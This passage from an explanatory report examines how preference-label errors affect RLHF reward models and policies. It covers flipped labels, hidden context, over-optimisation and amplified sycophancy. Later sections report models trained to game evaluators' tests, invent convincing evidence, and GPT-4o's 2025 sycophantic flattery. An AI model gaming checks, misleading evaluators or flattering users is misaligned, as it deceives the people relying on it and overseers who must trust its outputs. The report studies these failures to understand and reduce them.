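- *Non-attitudes* (25 cases): the answer offered little basis for a preference. One person rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100.
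- *Preferences formed on the spot* (14 cases): someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.
- *Faulty measurement* (4 cases): one answer merely repeated the user's prompt, and the same person rated it 47 and 1.
- *Real but unsettled preferences* (1 case).

Non-attitudes thus make up 57% of these 44 cases, but all of the cases were already inconsistent, so the figure can't be used to estimate the share of non-attitudes in PRISM as a whole. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. Only the faulty measurements clearly resemble label errors. A choice between two greetings that seem equally good is just a tie. Collecting more such labels adds noise, and developers can't correct them because there is no correct label.

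The wording of a question can also change people's answers. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in more technical language. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of this, because the data excluded people who had failed attention checks. The second request may have been harder to understand, in which case missing knowledge may be part of what looks like an unstable preference.

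Dropping inconsistent labellers to reduce errors can change the verdicts. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The original verdicts were not necessarily wrong, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. These labels are also ratings of harm, not choices between two answers, and whether such filtering improves a reward model is still unknown.

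### The labeller's state

The same person may also judge differently after working with upsetting material for hours. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under lasting strain may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. Such a choice is close to a label error if a rested labeller would reverse it.

In a simple model, strain affects a share $f$ of the labels and raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by $\delta$ in those, so the overall chance rises by $f\delta$. With $f$ at 20% and $\delta$ at 15 percentage points, it rises from, say, 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this shift, because the error is systematic. If labellers also influence or resemble one another because they share an employer, a schedule or a set of tasks, their labels contain less information than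 the same number of independent labels. For example, with 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are worth only about 48 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that this happens in preference labelling. Most public reports of psychological strain concern content moderation and safety labelling, and all the numbers in their model are illustrative. They propose an audit that compares labellers' choices with session length and the share of distressing prompts they have recently seen. The hypothesis would lose support if the choices stayed stable over time after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions. Auditors would need records of who labelled what and when, but public datasets often omit labellers' identities and rarely include their workload or breaks.

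## What wrong labels do to a reward model

The effect of wrong labels on a reward model depends less on the error rate than on whether the errors favour particular answers. If a quarter of the labels in a dataset are wrong, the reward model may still put most answers in the right order, or it may always score one kind of wrong answer too high.

### How random flips shrink the scores

Take a pair in which a share $p$ of the labels would favour answer A if nobody made a mistake. Now let every label have the same probability $\eta$ of landing on the wrong answer. A recorded label then favours A in two cases: the labeller preferred A and the label is intact, or the labeller preferred B and the label flipped. The observed share is

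$$p' = (1-\eta)\,p + \eta\,(1-p) \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

The flips shrink every share's distance from one half by the same factor. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a share $p$ corresponds to a score gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the scores move closer together too. The table shows this for a pair in which 90% of labellers prefer A.

| Share of labels flipped | Observed share for A | Fitted score gap | Labels needed near an even choice |
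|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1× |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6× |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 4× |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25× |

A stays ahead as long as $\eta$ is below one half, but it takes more labels to be sure that A is ahead. The flips multiply the distance of A's share from 50% by $1-2\eta$, while the random scatter in that share falls only with the square root of the number of labels. When the choice is nearly even, reaching the same certainty therefore takes about $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many labels. For the pair in the table, flipping a quarter of the labels raises the number needed about ninefold, although such a clear pair needs few labels to begin with.

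Large reward gaps shrink the most. With a quarter of the labels flipped, no answer can win more than 75% of its comparisons, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.10 however bad the other answer is. True gaps of 2.2 and 5 become 0.85 and 1.08, so a disastrous answer looks hardly worse than a mediocre one.

The smaller gaps also weaken the next stage of training. Suppose $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 1. A gap of 2.20 then makes the best policy's odds of A against B 9 times the starting model's, while a gap of 0.85 makes them only 2.3 times as high. A developer can lower $\beta$ to compensate, but this also strengthens the effect of any other mistakes in the scores.

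### Experiments with flipped labels

Before researchers used RLHF on chatbots, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues studied such errors in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They trained agents to play nine video games from comparisons of 1.7-second clips. In most experiments a program produced the labels from the true game score, so the team could add mistakes at any rate. Human contractors got 5–10% of their labels wrong. Error rates like that did little harm in most games but serious harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Points are so rare in that game that most pairs of clips contain none, which probably makes each mistake on the remaining pairs more harmful. The team already assumed in training that 10% of answers were random, so they replaced the predicted probability $p$ with $0.9p + 0.05$, the formula above with $\eta = 0.05$.

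The contractors' consistent habits caused a different problem. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The learned reward then sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the poor results of human labels in these two games to the contractors' attempts to guide the agent in this way. The contractors may have meant well, so these labels are not clearly errors, but more labels of this kind would not have helped.

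Reward models for language behave much as the formula predicts. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. Llama2-7B on HH kept the least, at 78.9%. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models held up, because a model that guesses is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, for example, 78.9% of that is an accuracy of about 55%.

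Flipping labels reduced the reward models' confidence more than their accuracy. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the probability that the models gave to the chosen answer moved towards 50% on every dataset. The shift was faster on HH and Chatbot Arena than on the other two, which the researchers take as a hint that HH was noisier from the start. If a quarter of HH's labels were already wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all its labels would bring the share of wrong labels to 40%, because some flips would correct existing errors.

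Their results also show calibration error improving as the labels get worse. Calibration error is the average difference between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For UltraFeedback, it fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped. But a model that gives every answer a 50% chance has no calibration error, and it is useless for choosing between answers.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of labels with random ones, about half of which are right by luck. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 84.3% without added noise, 75.7% with half the labels random and 72.2% with three quarters random. It fell to chance level only when all the labels were random. Accuracy held up better on safety questions than on reasoning and difficult chat questions. The reasoning scores look unstable, though, at 72.2% with a quarter of the labels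 random, 61.9% with half and 72.4% with three quarters. In simulations with known rewards, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that noisier comparisons led to worse results on average and more variation between runs.

Random errors may not be entirely neutral in practice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH with up to half the labels flipped. In DeBERTa, the smaller of the two models, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. The formula doesn't explain this rise, because it shrinks every preference towards zero. Perhaps a model with limited data can still learn a simple pattern such as length when the flips have obscured subtler ones.

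In Wu's experiment, flipping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap for DeBERTa, and flipping 33% halved it for the larger Gemma-2-2B. Under the formula, a small gap should halve at 25% and a large one at a lower percentage, so the formula fits Gemma only roughly. Wu estimated the 16% and 33% figures from a curve through results at five error rates, so they are somewhat uncertain.

### Errors on the hard pairs

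Real errors are often instance-dependent, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) assumes, and Pan and colleagues show why this matters for training. If the label for item $x$ is wrong with probability $\rho(x)$ (rho), the expected loss on that item is

$$(1-\rho(x))\times(\text{loss against the right label}) \;+\; \rho(x)\times(\text{loss against the wrong label})$$

When $\rho(x)$ is above one half, the wrong label has more weight than the right one. For example, if labellers are wrong 60% of the time on a tenth of the pairs and 5% of the time on the rest, only 10.5% of all labels are wrong, but a model that fits the labels well will rank the answers in that tenth of the pairs backwards.

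Wu directly compared different ways of placing the same number of errors. One set of reward models learned from HH after Wu had flipped the 30% of labels with the smallest score gaps, the hard pairs. Another learned from HH with the 30% largest gaps flipped, the easy pairs. Errors on hard pairs nearly wiped out the difference between chosen and rejected answers, while errors on easy pairs left it largely intact. For DeBERTa, Wu also counted how many test pairs each model ordered differently from one trained on the original labels:

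| Flipped labels | Test pairs in a different order |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| 30%, easy pairs | 23% |
| 30%, hard pairs | 40% |
| 50% at random | 44% |

This is worrying, because labellers make most of their mistakes on hard pairs. Wu's explanation is that close calls contribute most to what a reward model learns. But a wrong label on an easy pair should also have a strong effect, since the loss is largest when a label contradicts a confident score.

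The result is also hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' finding that the language model improved when they flipped the 25% of HH labels that a reward model contradicted. A contradicted label has a negative score gap, so its gap should be among the smallest. The two findings fit together if Wu's hard pairs mostly had gaps close to zero, whether positive or negative. Until somebody repeats the comparison with other datasets and larger models, the result is good evidence that it matters where the errors fall, but weaker evidence about where they do the most harm.

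### When most labellers miss the bug

Neither of these experiments used errors that favour one kind of answer. In the earlier median example, function A is plain and correct, while function B has comments but fails on most lists of even length. Suppose 70% of labellers cannot find the bug, and 80% of those choose B because it looks better. The other 30% find the bug and choose A. B gets 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, of the labels, and the reward model learns to score it 0.24 points above A.

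If the uninformed labellers had tossed a coin instead, B would have won only 35% of the labels, and A would have come out 0.62 points ahead. The labellers know exactly as much in both cases. A majority vote makes the difference larger:

| What uninformed labellers do | One label favours B | Majority of 3 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% choose B | 56% | 59% | 89% |
| Toss a coin | 35% | 28% | about 0.1% |

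With 100 labels, B's 56% has a margin of error of about ten points, so a careful developer would treat the pair as undecided. With 10,000 labels the margin is one point, and B's lead looks certain.

More generally, if a share $u$ of labellers is uninformed and a share $h$ of those choose the wrong answer, the wrong answer wins when $uh$ is greater than one half. If $h$ is 80%, this happens when more than 62.5% of labellers miss the bug. If $h$ is 50%, it can't happen. Judging by how developers did in Liu and colleagues' study, assuming that 70% of labellers miss the bug is probably too pessimistic for ordinary bugs in short programs but realistic for security flaws.

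The reward model may still learn that correctness matters. If the same labellers compare two functions with equally good comments, only one of which has the bug, the informed 30% choose the correct function and the rest have to guess, so the correct function wins 65% of the labels. A model trained on both kinds of pairs can learn that correct code is better, but that good comments matter more than correctness.

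### Hidden context and the Borda count

The dataset does not record which labellers found the bug. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. Their examples include the labeller's identity, lapses of judgement and instructions that differed between parts of a dataset. What a labeller knows also fits this definition.

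They prove what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such a mixture. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all labellers who choose $a$ over $b$, with one half for a tie, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of possible answers. The Borda count of an answer is its average share of the votes against every answer in the set:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

A reward model's scores rank answers in exactly the order of their Borda counts if the model is trained on unlimited labels, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model is flexible enough to give each answer any score. The Borda count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

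This confirms that uniform random flips are fairly harmless. They turn each Borda count into $\eta + (1-2\eta)\,\mathrm{BC}(a)$, which leaves the order unchanged. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for labellers who misjudge the value of each answer. If the misjudgements are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, the learned order matches the order of the average values under mild conditions. A hidden bug breaks this assumption because labellers overrate B but not A.

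The Borda count can put a wrong answer first even when most labellers are right about every pair. A third function, C, has a few comments but doesn't sort the list. Suppose 60% of labellers test the code and rank the functions A, B, C, since B at least works on lists of odd length. The other 40% judge by appearance and rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
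| A (correct, plain) | 50% | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| B (wrong, well commented) | 40% | 50% | 100% | 0.63 |
| C (worse, some comments) | 40% | 0% | 50% | 0.30 |

A beats B and C by 60% to 40% each, but B has the highest Borda count because all the labellers prefer it to C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these shares scores B about 0.3 points above A. A developer who looked only at the direct comparison of A and B would see that most labellers chose A, the right answer. Something like this could happen whenever labellers rank several answers to one prompt, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. In most datasets, however, each prompt has only two answers, so the effect would have to come from the model generalising across prompts.

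Choices also don't record how strongly a labeller prefers one answer. In the main example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, most users of a college advice chatbot come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for poorer students, while a few users badly need that information. If every choice counts the same, the model learns to leave the grants out, although mentioning them has the higher average value. Differences in what labellers know can have the same effect. Suppose answer A is working code without comments, and answer B has comments but also a hidden bug. If working code is worth 10 points and comments are worth 2, a labeller who has found the bug puts A ahead by 8, and one who hasn't puts B ahead by 2. If 30% find it, A is ahead by one point on average, but B wins 70% of the choices. Numerical ratings would preserve this information, at least if people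 used the scale in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from choices alone, even with unlimited labels.

### Why good accuracy can hide the damage

Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Accuracy ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. In Wu's experiment, flipping 10% of the training labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model ordered 11% of the test pairs differently. Two models trained on identical labels would probably disagree on some pairs too, so not all of that 11% is due to the flips.

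The held-out labels usually come from the same labellers, so a reward model can lose accuracy by preferring the correct answer. Suppose 5% of the test pairs resemble the two median functions, with 56% of their labels favouring the wrong answer, and a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels on the other pairs. Its overall accuracy is 74.1% if it always prefers the buggy function and 73.5% if it always prefers the correct one. A developer choosing between two such models by accuracy would pick the one that had learned the error.

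An average can also hide a serious fault in a small class of answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained three reward models on HH, whose labellers judged helpfulness in one part of the dataset and harmlessness in the other. They measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

| Training labels | Accuracy on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful answer |
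|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The most accurate model made the worst choices on the jailbreak prompts. These failures come from mixing two criteria and can occur without label errors, but a helpfulness test would have missed them whatever their cause.

A rise in a reward model's own scores also doesn't show that it is picking better answers. Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, had each reward model pick the answer it scored highest, and judged the picks with a reference reward model trained on the original HH labels. When half the training labels had been randomly flipped, the reference model rated the picks no better than randomly chosen answers. Yet the faulty model's own score for its pick kept rising as it had more answers to choose from. The highest of 64 varying scores is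 usually higher than the highest of four, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. The reference model learned from the original errors in HH, so the experiment measures only the damage from the added flips.

Wu used statistical tests to detect such damage even when only 10% of the labels were flipped. The tests compared several reward models with others trained on the original labels, which a developer whose only dataset contains the errors cannot do. Wu also recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback affected which answer counted as better in nearly half of the examples, and that people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

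An independent benchmark with gold labels from tests is a better check, provided it includes pairs in which the wrong program looks better. When the correct and faulty programs have equally good comments, 65% of the labels from the labellers in the median example favour the correct one, so a reward model trained on their labels can choose it every time. The same model may still score the commented function B above the plain function A, and a benchmark without such pairs would miss that error.

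## What the trained model learns from judges who can be fooled

A reward model can rank nearly every pair in a benchmark correctly, and a policy trained on its scores can still learn to write wrong answers. The benchmark tests the reward model on answers that some model wrote earlier. During training, the policy changes until it mostly writes answers that score highly, and some of those score highly only because the reward model scores them incorrectly.

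### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

Suppose a model writes correct and faulty programs equally often. The reward model gives every correct program a score of 1 and 99% of faulty programs a score of −1. The other 1% of faulty programs have a feature that the reward model badly overrates, so they score 5. This reward model ranks a random correct program above a random faulty one 99% of the time.

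A developer now uses it for best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N programs for the same task and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

| Programs written | Chance that the chosen one is faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The scores filter out ordinary faulty programs when there are only a few to choose from, but a pool of hundreds usually contains at least one overrated program, which then gets the top score. Overrated programs make up only 0.5% of what the model writes, so a set of 200 labelled programs would contain about one. Labels collected before training therefore provide little information about the answers that matter most afterwards.

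Reinforcement learning has much the same effect, because it makes high-scoring answers more common. Researchers call the resulting decline over-optimisation. To study it, they usually let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the human labeller, so that they can measure true quality as often as they like. They train a smaller reward model on its judgements, then train a policy on the smaller model's scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives this formula for the gain:

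$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is again the divergence between the policy and the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its dataset. The gain is largest at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and falls to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, about 2.7 times as far from the starting model.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it produced the same pattern when GPT-4 judged the answers. Adding a length correction didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

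Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer can usefully go with a given number of labels. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy can then improve on the starting model's average by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 10%. Random noise in the labels doesn't change the form of this law,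 either in the theory or in experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. However, the gold reward model's judgement counts as the truth in these experiments, so its labels contain no systematic errors.

When labels contain systematic errors, training can turn a slight preference among labellers into a strong habit of the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the condition under which training makes a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claim, more common. The ideal policy for a reward $r$ and a penalty weight $\beta$ shows the behaviour more often than the starting model exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers to a prompt.

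In the earlier median example, 56% of labels favoured the faulty function, so its score was 0.24 points higher than the correct one's. Suppose the starting model writes the faulty function 10% of the time and the correct one otherwise. Training raises the faulty share to 12% with $\beta$ at 1, to 55% with $\beta$ at 0.1, and to 93% with $\beta$ at 0.05. A higher $\beta$ limits this increase by penalising departures from the starting model more strongly, but it also limits what the policy can learn from the correct labels.

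Shapira and colleagues add that training has almost nothing to amplify if the starting model almost never shows the behaviour. They also note that the average score of each kind of answer determines the direction of change when training is weak, but a few extremely high scores can reverse it when training is strong, much as in the best-of-N example. In their experiments, reward gaps were common and predicted the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

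### Random errors and lost performance

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, varied the error rate in the labels and measured the policy itself. They fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. Each model wrote eight answers per prompt, which the team grouped into four pairs. A larger gold reward model then judged the pairs, and the team corrupted its judgements in one of three ways:

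- *Random noise* flips every label with the same probability.
- *Stochastic noise* follows the Bradley-Terry model, so close pairs get more wrong labels than clear ones.
- *Gaussian noise* adds a random amount to each answer's score before the comparison, which also affects close pairs most.

The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the DPO-trained model's answer above the starting model's. As long as fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by ten percentage points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model slightly with 45% of the labels wrong, but made it worse with 50%.

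This pattern roughly fits the earlier calculation for random label flips. On close pairs, labels with a 30% error rate carry about as much information as 16% as many correct labels, and at a 45% error rate the figure falls to 1%. A large dataset can lose most of its information before the model gets much worse, but by then little information remains.

At the same error rate, all three kinds of noise did similar harm, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the rate matters more than the type. That is hard to reconcile with Wu's finding that errors on hard pairs damage a reward model far more than errors on easy ones. Their comparison also doesn't cover systematic errors, since none of the three kinds favours answers with a particular feature. The gold reward model was also trained on the public datasets, so it probably shares some of their original errors.

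A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't reduce the harm, and sometimes made it worse. Discarding pairs with a small score gap helped against the two kinds of noise that mainly affect such pairs, even when it removed more than half the data. It didn't help against uniform random flips, which are equally likely on every pair. The team estimated the score gaps with the gold reward model, which a real developer wouldn't have.

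These experiments measure how much less the model improves than it could have. They don't show whether people find the remaining mistakes harder to recognise. To test that, researchers have to ask people to judge answers from before and after training, then compare those judgements with gold labels.

### A reward that resembles a hurried check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies this in programming and in questions about long texts. The programming problems came from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic tasks with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its task. The starting model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which the team had first fine-tuned on correct solutions.

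The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study to see how people checked programs. The participants relied heavily on tests they wrote themselves. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The team therefore gave the policy a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often, and 0 otherwise.

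To check whether this reward resembled human judgement, they compared it with the verdicts of the people in the main study. The correlation was 0.59, slightly below the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. People's verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with actual correctness, so the reward predicted their approval somewhat better than full correctness did. Such a reward goes wrong with the median functions if the two simplest tests are lists of odd length, because the faulty function then gets full marks.

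Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience, then judged programs the model had written before and after training. The team had hired 20 and dropped those who cheated or were careless during their own training phase. The students had ten minutes per program, could write tests and run the code, and didn't know which model had written it. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

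For the other task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from the QuALITY dataset, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. For this task, the team started from Llama-2-7B and used two learned reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one that learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

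In all three experiments, people approved of the model's answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more often correct:

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Evaluation error, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
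| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The evaluation error is the share of all verdicts that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated this rate only for problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so its rise can't come from a change in which problems the model failed.

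The students didn't become careless either. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 seconds before the model was trained, and wrote slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors on the trained model's programs, although with so few people the increase is only just significant (p = 0.049). The evidence is stronger for the questions (p = 0.003 in both experiments).

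If a developer had used the students' verdicts as labels for another round of training, the data would have been far worse. Having people judge the policy's latest answers is a natural way to correct a reward model, but it works only for mistakes that people can find. Even if all the errors were random, the rise in the error rate from 31.3% to 45.7% would mean that a developer needs about 19 times as many labels on close pairs for the same certainty.

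### How the answers changed

Before training, faulty programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training, some passed all three to five of the student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but the student could easily see its fault.

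In two of the cases that Wen and colleagues describe in detail, the trained model's faulty program passed fewer of the full tests than the starting model's, and in two others it passed more. People find it harder to fault a program that is nearly right, so part of the rise in false positives may come from smaller bugs rather than better-hidden ones.

The faulty programs also became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more branches and loops, so the students had to rely more on their tests, which these programs tended to pass. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The reward depended only on two test results, so making the code harder to read did not directly raise or lower it.

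In the question task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but evaluators found the trained model's more convincing. One answer cited made-up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator gave those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer. Before training, an argument might begin by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, so the evaluator could tell that something was wrong.

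This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone. It matches the deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' theorem, where behaviour looks better to the labeller because the labeller overestimates it more. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that almost perfectly identifies models deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model.

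A control experiment supports the view that the flawed reward was the cause. The team trained a model on true correctness instead, which for programs meant passing all the tests in APPS, and this model solved more problems. People's false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards, and their confidence in their verdicts on programs became better justified.

### Objections to the experiments

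Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code of these experiments and reran one of them. They found serious problems in the question task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they couldn't tell whether an answer was right and could only score how convincing the argument sounded. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, and GPT-4o classified this shortened text as lacking the information needed to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The policy could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to argue convincingly.

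They also noticed that after training, their copies of the model each chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passage, switching to Llama-3.1-8B and asking for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the full passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the original decline depended on the older model or the earlier prompts as well as on the missing text, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts.

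According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The team's first author pointed out that judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, including a tool that checked quotations. They also object that Wen's team presents its method as standard RLHF and doesn't mention the missing text in the paper.

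The reply is partly right about labelling. A labeller with three minutes can't read 5,000 tokens carefully, and a reward model trained on such judgements may well learn to score the argument more than the facts. But in ordinary training the policy can read the whole document. Cutting the document short removed the honest way to earn a higher reward, which probably made the misleading way look much more common than it would otherwise be. The table's figures for the question task are therefore poor estimates of what normal RLHF does.

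The programming result holds up better, but it has problems too. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the policy's programs could have at most 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense code that the students found hard to read. But the control model learned to solve more problems, presumably under the same limits, so the cut-off descriptions alone don't explain why correctness barely changed with the simpler reward. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming task or repeat the study with human evaluators for either task. They accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

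The programming experiment, if its result is sound, shows that a model can learn to satisfy a check without doing the task, and that people who use a similar check then accept more of its mistakes. It doesn't directly show what wrong preference labels do, because the researchers designed the reward themselves instead of training a reward model on labels. A reward model trained on students' choices might have penalised unreadable code, or it might have added other weaknesses, such as giving higher scores to commented code.

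Both starting models had only seven billion parameters and are far behind current ones. A stronger model could more often earn the reward by writing a correct program, but when it failed, its bugs might be harder to find. The ten-minute limit is less of a concern, because the developers in Liu and colleagues' study took an average of 7.8 minutes to compare two programs, though the tasks were mostly short exercises. Still, Gong and colleagues' experts needed 34 minutes per item when they wrote proper tests, and nobody has repeated Wen and colleagues' study with that much time.

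### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also mentions changes to how the model used its memory of a user and more recent data. OpenAI published no experiment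 that isolates the effect of the ratings, so nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed.

Not all of those ratings were label errors, since some users may simply like agreement. Others rated advice before they could know how it would turn out. A user who gets enthusiastic support for quitting their job can rate the answer at once but learns only months later whether the advice was good. If they would then take back the thumbs-up, the original rating was an error caused by missing information. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), lends some support to this explanation, since it says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

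Chandna and colleagues accept that feedback from users has led to such problems in real products, but distinguish it from the judgements of paid labellers. The distinction is fair, since a labeller usually judges an answer to somebody else and has less reason to like it for agreeing with the user. The GPT-4o case is therefore evidence that training can amplify a weakness in human approval, but weaker evidence that ordinary preference labels have the same effect.

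OpenAI's checks before the release had some of the same weakness as the new reward. The standard evaluations looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users in the A/B test liked it. It later called that decision a mistake and said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process.

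## Giving labellers more information

If a labeller picks the wrong answer because they couldn't see its flaw, the natural remedy is to show them the flaw. For the two median functions, a developer could let the labeller run both programs, or provide a written critique that mentions lists of even length. The developer could also allow more time, hire someone who knows Python better, or ask for the judgement only after somebody has used the function and found out whether its result was right. Paying labellers for accuracy may also lead them to look for the information themselves.

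### Running the program

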